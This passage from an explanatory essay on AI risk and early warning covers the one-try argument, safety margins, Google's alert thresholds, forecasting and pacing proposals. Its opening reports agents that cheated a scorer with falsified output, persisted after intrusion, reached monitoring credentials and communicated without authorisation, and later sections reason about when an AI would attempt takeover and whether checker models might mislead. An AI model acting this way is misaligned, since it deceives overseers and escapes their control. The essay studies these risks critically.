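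The July agents had made some progress towards the second possibility, since they had access to the monitoring tool's credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different model also regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind, so an intrusion could outlast the agents that began it. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts examined contained deliberately falsified output. These attempts were crude and easy to spot. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Some agents refused to take part in the attack because they judged it unethical.

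Ajeya Cotra, one of the lead investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Platformer reports. That distance can't be measured, and the rest of the way may be much harder, since these agents never had to survive a determined attempt to shut them down or hide from people looking for them. Cotra's comparison with the recent past is more informative. The cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier was far less serious, and she expected abilities to grow just as fast over the next six months. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* quotes her as unsure whether there would be another warning shot "before it's too late".

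OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot, and people acted on it. Besides OpenAI's own measures, 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other developers and a bill to ban superintelligence. But OpenAI had already had far smaller incidents in May and June, and a prompt response to any of them could have prevented the break-in. The usefulness of a warning shot depends on whether the person who sees it has the authority to stop the work.

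### The argument that there is only one try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that even a well-studied warning of this kind would be enough. Bostrom argued that nobody can learn from a disaster without survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares add that experience with weaker AI cannot teach people what they would have needed to learn from such a disaster.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, draws a line at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone or to resist correction. People can safely run tests only before that point, but the methods they test have to work after it. The two situations differ because an AI system that cannot take over has no real opportunity to betray anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted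 as dictator of a country. He may behave well in the town because the residents are watching and could throw him out, so his behavior there is little guide to what he would do with an army.

Researchers could try to trick a weak AI system into believing that it had a chance to take over. But a system that falls for the trick is less capable than one that could actually take over, and it has only seen a fake opportunity. Researchers could also study the weak system's internals to predict how a stronger one would behave, but the prediction would depend on a theory that nobody had tested on the stronger system.

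People who notice a mistake can correct it only if their means of correction still works. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* with Viking 1, a spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers could correct faults by sending new software from Earth. In 1982 they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna. The lander could no longer receive any update, including one that would have repaired the error, and NASA never regained contact. Developers could similarly lose the ability to correct an AI system if it disabled its monitors or prevented its own retraining.

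Yudkowsky does not claim that experience with weaker systems is worthless. NASA had learned a great deal from earlier missions, understood the physics very well and tested the Mars Observer on Earth, but it still lost the probe in 1993. Researchers understand AI systems much less well. He also accepts that many individual mistakes will be survivable, just as a country can survive many lost battles in a war it can lose only once.

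In *Will there be warning shots?*, he and Soares predict that early incidents will be ambiguous, will come from AI too weak to show the real danger, and will teach developers little. They say that when an AI system misbehaves, developers merely retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, whereas NASA could identify the probable causes of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967 and redesign the spacecraft.

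OpenAI did somewhat better in 2026, when it identified four patterns behind the attack: cheating, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals. It also showed that severe cheating and severe unauthorised communication had become more common during training. This diagnosis is useful, but it describes behavioural tendencies, whereas NASA could locate a faulty part. It therefore gives less assurance that a repair will hold in new conditions.

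### The reply that danger appears early

Critics accept that there will be a first time when failure could be fatal, but they disagree about how much people can learn before then. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which draws on work by the researchers Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, considers the book's core argument much weaker than its authors claim.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replies that people would not face the decisive moment with only today's knowledge, whether a dangerous tendency appears early or late. If it appears early, in AI systems that people can still control, researchers can study it and test remedies. If it appears late, the systems before it will be trustworthy enough to do much of the work of making their successors safe.

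The summer's incidents support the possibility of catching such behaviour early. The agents first wrote notes about missing files, then attacked their own developer's network, and only later attacked anyone else. They wrote down much of their reasoning, so investigators could read why they joined in. Researchers can recreate such behaviour in a contained setting and measure which remedies reduce it, as OpenAI did with its commercial safeguards.

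The late possibility is less secure, because people would have to know that the helpful systems were trustworthy. The investigators from METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to help read thousands of pages of transcripts. They saw no specific lies in its analysis, but Platformer reports that they could not rule out that it had misled them and were not confident they would have noticed. If people rely on AI systems to check more capable ones, a fault shared by both could go unnoticed.

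There is also some reason to expect a failed takeover attempt before a successful one. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggests that an AI system with only a 10% chance of success might act anyway, because it expects stronger systems to overtake it. If waiting a year would raise its chance to 95%, a system that calculated correctly would act at once only if it thought its chance of lasting the year unchanged was below about 11% (10 divided by 95). AI companies replace their models often, so some systems might put their chance that low, but one that expected its successor to share its goals could still wait. A system that calculated badly might also act too early and so give people a warning, much as the July agents took large risks for no gain in score. The essay adds that if people survived such an attempt, that would not show how a system with a 95% chance would behave.

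The value of the early evidence depends partly on how long people have to use it. One commenter on *The Problem*, which also argues that superintelligence would be fatal, estimates that three years of work with near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. Yudkowsky and Soares think the final step changes so much that extra years of study would not be enough, while their critics think those years could provide most of the necessary knowledge.

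### Observations that would favour each side

Neither side can run the decisive experiment, but researchers can check how well lessons from one generation of models apply to the next.

| What to check | Favours learning from weaker systems | Favours the one-try argument |
|---|---|---|
| Remedies | A remedy for cheating in one model also works, unchanged, in much more capable ones | Developers need a new remedy for each generation |
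| Order of appearance | Mild forms of a dangerous behaviour come months before severe ones | A severe form appears with no milder one before it |
| Effect of being watched | Models behave the same whether or not they can recognise a test | Models behave well mainly when they recognise a test |
| Detection | Monitors catch unfamiliar misbehaviour that researchers have planted | Researchers discover by accident what the monitors missed |

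The Hugging Face incident supports the critics on the order of events, since the first note came 60 days before the break-in, but it supports Yudkowsky and Soares on remedies. OpenAI says it had patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it had seen, but more capable models found more complex ones.

We would learn more from failures in these checks than from successes. If a remedy works on one model but not on the next, and people can still control both, there is little reason to trust it across a larger gap. Even if a remedy carried over to ten new generations of models in a row, the chance of failure at each step could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence, and the step to a system that can resist correction may be larger than any of those ten.

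## Forecasts and margins: how early a warning can come

A contagious pathogen could spread before a company had built any safeguards, and OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test of their hacking ability. A rule that takes effect when a model first has the dangerous ability gives people too little time in both cases, so they need warning before models reach that point.

### Sizing the margin

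A safety margin is the gap between the ability level that triggers a warning and the level at which a model becomes dangerous. It has to be wide enough for developers to finish the safeguards before a model crosses it.

Suppose that a measure of ability doubles every four months and that the safeguards take 12 months to build. Ability will double three times while the work goes on, so the alarm must sound at one eighth of the dangerous level. In general,

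alarm level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(T/d),

where T is the time the safeguards take and d is the doubling time. One measure that has grown in roughly this way is the length of the software tasks a model can finish, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If the danger began at 80-hour tasks, developers would have to start work on the safeguards when models could do 10-hour tasks.

The table gives the alarm level as a share of the dangerous level.

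| Ability doubles every | Safeguards take 12 months | Safeguards take 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 63% |
| 4 months | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 months | 6% | 40% |
| 2 months | 1.6% | 25% |

The right-hand column shows how much preparation helps. A company that has already done eight months of the work can use a later alarm, which will cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic, for example, had done much of its work before Claude Opus 4. But the calculation requires an estimate of T, and nobody can estimate how long it will take to build safeguards that haven't been specified. Stelling and colleagues found that the 12 companies they assessed tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance.

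Gaps between tests also delay the warning. A company that tests its models every three months may notice a crossing up to three months late, so it has to allow 15 months instead of 12 and set the alarm at about 7%.

The margin fails if growth speeds up after the alarm. With the alarm at one eighth of the dangerous level and a doubling time that falls from four months to two, models become dangerous in six months, when the safeguards are half finished. A jump in ability between models can leave even less time. If the next model is four times as able as the one that set off the alarm, four months remain at the original doubling time. If a model just below the alarm level has a successor ten times as able, the successor is already dangerous when it sets off the alarm. To leave a full year after a tenfold jump, the alarm would have to be set at one eightieth of the dangerous level, where it would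 probably apply to many harmless models.

Jumps of that size are possible without a new model. Researchers achieved a twentyfold gain on a hacking benchmark, partly through better tools. At one doubling every four months, a gain that large would take about 17 months.

### Scores that hide the distance

Many test scores can't double in this way, because they stop at 100%. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older hacking test but completed none of the 13 in a newer one from start to finish. The older test had almost no room left to show progress and the newer one had not yet shown any, so neither score shows how many months away the dangerous level was. A model that fails all 13 challenges could also have a true success rate of up to about 21% on similar challenges, with 95% confidence.

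A steady improvement can look like a jump when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack requires ten steps and fails if any one fails. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the attack once in about 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60%. Testers who record only completed attacks will see almost nothing for a long time and then a sudden rise. Testers who score each step will see the improvement much earlier, although they still have to guess how the steps combine.

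The amount of computing used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, is known before anyone tests the finished model, and many laws rely on it. But Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies have turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. These methods can make a model more capable without any increase in pretraining.

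Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A developer can watch it fall during training as the model's predictions improve. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, misses improvements made after pretraining, and does not show which abilities a model has at a given value. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could manipulate it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text less well but could still be extremely capable. They support such a limit, but prefer other ways of slowing development. As a warning, perplexity is probably most useful for showing that progress has sped up and that existing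 margins have become too small.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind (2024) said it would run early-warning evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level. Under the current framework, from April 2026, Google sets an alert threshold to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Its testers give the model tools and extra computing so that the result also covers systems others may build with it. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the dangerous level and draw up a response plan.

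This design guards against missing the danger between two assessments, but it leaves enough time for safeguards only if Google can build them in that interval. If the next assessment is six months away and the safeguards take 12 months to build, an alarm that works as intended still comes six months late. The framework also lets Google wait until a model has reached the dangerous level before choosing specific safeguards. To cover this gap, Google DeepMind said in the 2024 version that if safeguards were not ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing.

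Google's alert for cyberattack capability has come at least two releases ahead of the dangerous level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold, but Google concluded that it had not reached the dangerous level. Gemini 3 Pro also reached only the alert threshold, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google as reporting the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google used safeguards in the meantime.

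Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to set off Google's early warning for biological risk, and Google could not at first rule out that it had already reached the dangerous level. Further analysis showed that it had not. If it had, the warning would have given no advance notice.

Google then revised its method to reflect expected real-world harm more directly, and Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the biological alarm. It scored higher than Deep Think on one set of laboratory questions and about the same on the virology test, so the alarm stopped because Google had changed the criterion. The change may well have been correct, since high scores on such questions are weak evidence of danger, and Google kept its safeguards in place. But a company can also suppress a valid alarm by changing its criterion. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April 2026 version,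 welcomes the framework's lower thresholds for lesser harms but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Google's first threshold for AI research has a different weakness, which is that a model reaches it only after Google has used the model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Early warning matters most here, because faster research would shorten every other margin at once.

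### Predicting rare behaviour

Some forecasts concern what a finished model will do once many people use it. A company may test a model on a few thousand requests, and users may then send it billions, so a harmful answer that never appeared in testing could appear every day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to estimate the risk of a rare harmful response before it appears. For each test request, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will give the harmful response, even when that probability is far too small for the response to appear in an ordinary test. They then examine how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests rises.

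In a simplified example, the most dangerous of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of a million requests will produce a harmful answer about once in 100 attempts. The researchers' method fits a more careful curve to the extreme values, but the reasoning is similar.

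They tested the method on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and forecast the risk across up to a thousand times more requests than they had sampled. The forecasts were usually within a factor of ten of the risk measured in the larger samples. Wu and Hilton had earlier forecast something narrower, the chance that a model would produce one particular fragment of text.

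A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten is tolerable if the company only wants to know whether a behaviour will be common or almost unknown. When each case does serious harm, that error is large, because a forecast of one case in 100 days could mean one in ten days or one in 1,000 days. The forecast also depends on the test requests resembling real ones, but attackers deliberately search for requests that work. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also changed one another's behaviour by leaving notes, so their actions were not independent samples from one pattern of behaviour.

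The method also works only on a model that already exists. A company can use it to get a warning before release, in time to prevent the first misuse by a customer, but can't use it to learn which abilities the next model will have.

### What the experts expected

When no model exists yet to test, researchers can ask people for forecasts. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how AI abilities and safeguards would change that chance.

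The table shows the median expert's answers. The last column assumes the same risk continues for ten years, which the survey did not ask about.

| Situation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI has this ability, but developers keep models closed and guard them against misuse, and the law requires screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

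On these estimates, safeguards would remove more than 90% of the added risk, which supports acting early. But the estimate depends on the models being closed, and models with downloadable weights soon catch up.

The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but by April 2025, tests indicated that OpenAI's o3 already had. A company that relied on that forecast and began a year of work on safeguards in 2029 would have finished about five years late.

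Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the Active Site trial, expecting AI to help novices with laboratory work far more than it did. In its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that skilled generalists predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028.

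The two errors partly offset each other. AI reached the test score years sooner than the experts expected, but the score meant less for practical work than many had assumed. The present risk is therefore not necessarily 1.5% just because models have met the condition attached to that figure, though a trial of mid-2025 models gives little reassurance either.

Nobody can check the risk estimates the way tests checked the date, because even at a risk of 1.5% a year, ten years would probably pass without such an epidemic. Expert forecasts of this kind are useful for comparing safeguards, but much less useful for deciding how long a developer can wait before building them.

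### Waiting instead of predicting

A developer could do without a forecast by pausing for a fixed time whenever it has a more capable model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI abilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a legal waiting period, at first of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

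Somebody still has to judge whether a model is "significantly" more capable, but this is easier than predicting when it will become dangerous. The wait applies only to AI research. It gives people time to find out whether a model would sabotage its successors, but it does not by itself stop a customer from getting help with a pathogen.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

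Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of these measures using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. If companies applied a 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about 3.5 to 5 months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

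A wait can delay later milestones by more than its own length because it recurs with each generation of models. Gould and Bostock (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*) found, with the same model of progress, that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is no longer than that because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic's delay in pretraining happens only once, and the rest of its research continues, so the company can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

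All of these estimates come from one model of an unprecedented process, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The figure of two to three days is a fair estimate of the extra time that governments and other companies gain from the delay, but it doesn't include the benefit to Anthropic. Anthropic may gain the full six weeks for security work before training begins, regardless of how much the delay shifts a later milestone.

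The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei hoped in the September essay that pacing might gain a year or two, but in the published estimates both the 14-day and the 60-day waits fall far short of that.

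The dispute is largely about how long the safeguards take. If they take a year, a wait of 60 to 90 days covers between a sixth and a quarter of the work, which is enough if developers have done most of it beforehand. A wait of weeks would be too short if, as Lifland thinks, making superintelligence safe takes many years. Lifland wants a pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

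A waiting period can also cover more than research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company use a new model internally only for safety testing until a set number of days after giving an auditor a digital fingerprint of the weights. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, and the auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency. The company could keep training during the wait, because a ban would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing.

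The proposed waiting period would have reduced the risk from agents working inside a company, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of the kind the proposal allows. A waiting period therefore needs its own margin, with containment and monitoring ready before the first test.

### False alarms and late ones

An earlier alarm is wrong more often, so the choice of margin depends on how much harm a false alarm or a late one would do. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the harm from AI that enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The estimated chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. On average, this means 12,000 more deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion.

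If safeguards could remove all of this added risk, an alarm six months late would cost $50 billion on average. Suppose that running unneeded filters for six months costs $1 billion in computing, staff and blocked scientific questions, and that withholding a model for six months costs its users and developer $20 billion. These two figures are invented. The table shows how likely the danger must be for each response to be worthwhile.

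| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost of not responding if it is true | Worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | $1 billion | $50 billion | 2% |
| Withholding the model | $20 billion | $50 billion | 29% |

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that an alarm catches 19 of them but also goes off for 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 19 of its 117 alarms, or 16%, are true. Such an alarm is ample reason to switch on the filters, but not to withhold the model without further tests. A developer can therefore use an early alarm to start inexpensive preparation and a later, more reliable one to stop a release.

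The figures behind this are rough. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the bioterrorism estimate gave similar medians, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain. If being late did a tenth as much harm, filters would be worthwhile only above a 17% chance of danger, and the alarm in the example would fall just short of that threshold. If it did ten times as much harm, even withholding the model would be worthwhile above about a 4% chance.

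Experience is a poor guide to which mistake is worse. In this example, a company that was six months late would see no additional epidemic more than 99 times in 100, and might conclude that the delay had done no harm. False alarms, however, happen often and annoy people. Hearing many of them may also lead people to dismiss a true one, so a developer should include that risk when estimating the harm false alarms do.

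The irreversibility effect is another reason to accept false alarms when the response is as mild as a filter, which a company can remove the next month. It is a weaker reason for one company to stop for a long time on its own, because a less careful rival may take the lead and the company may never regain it.
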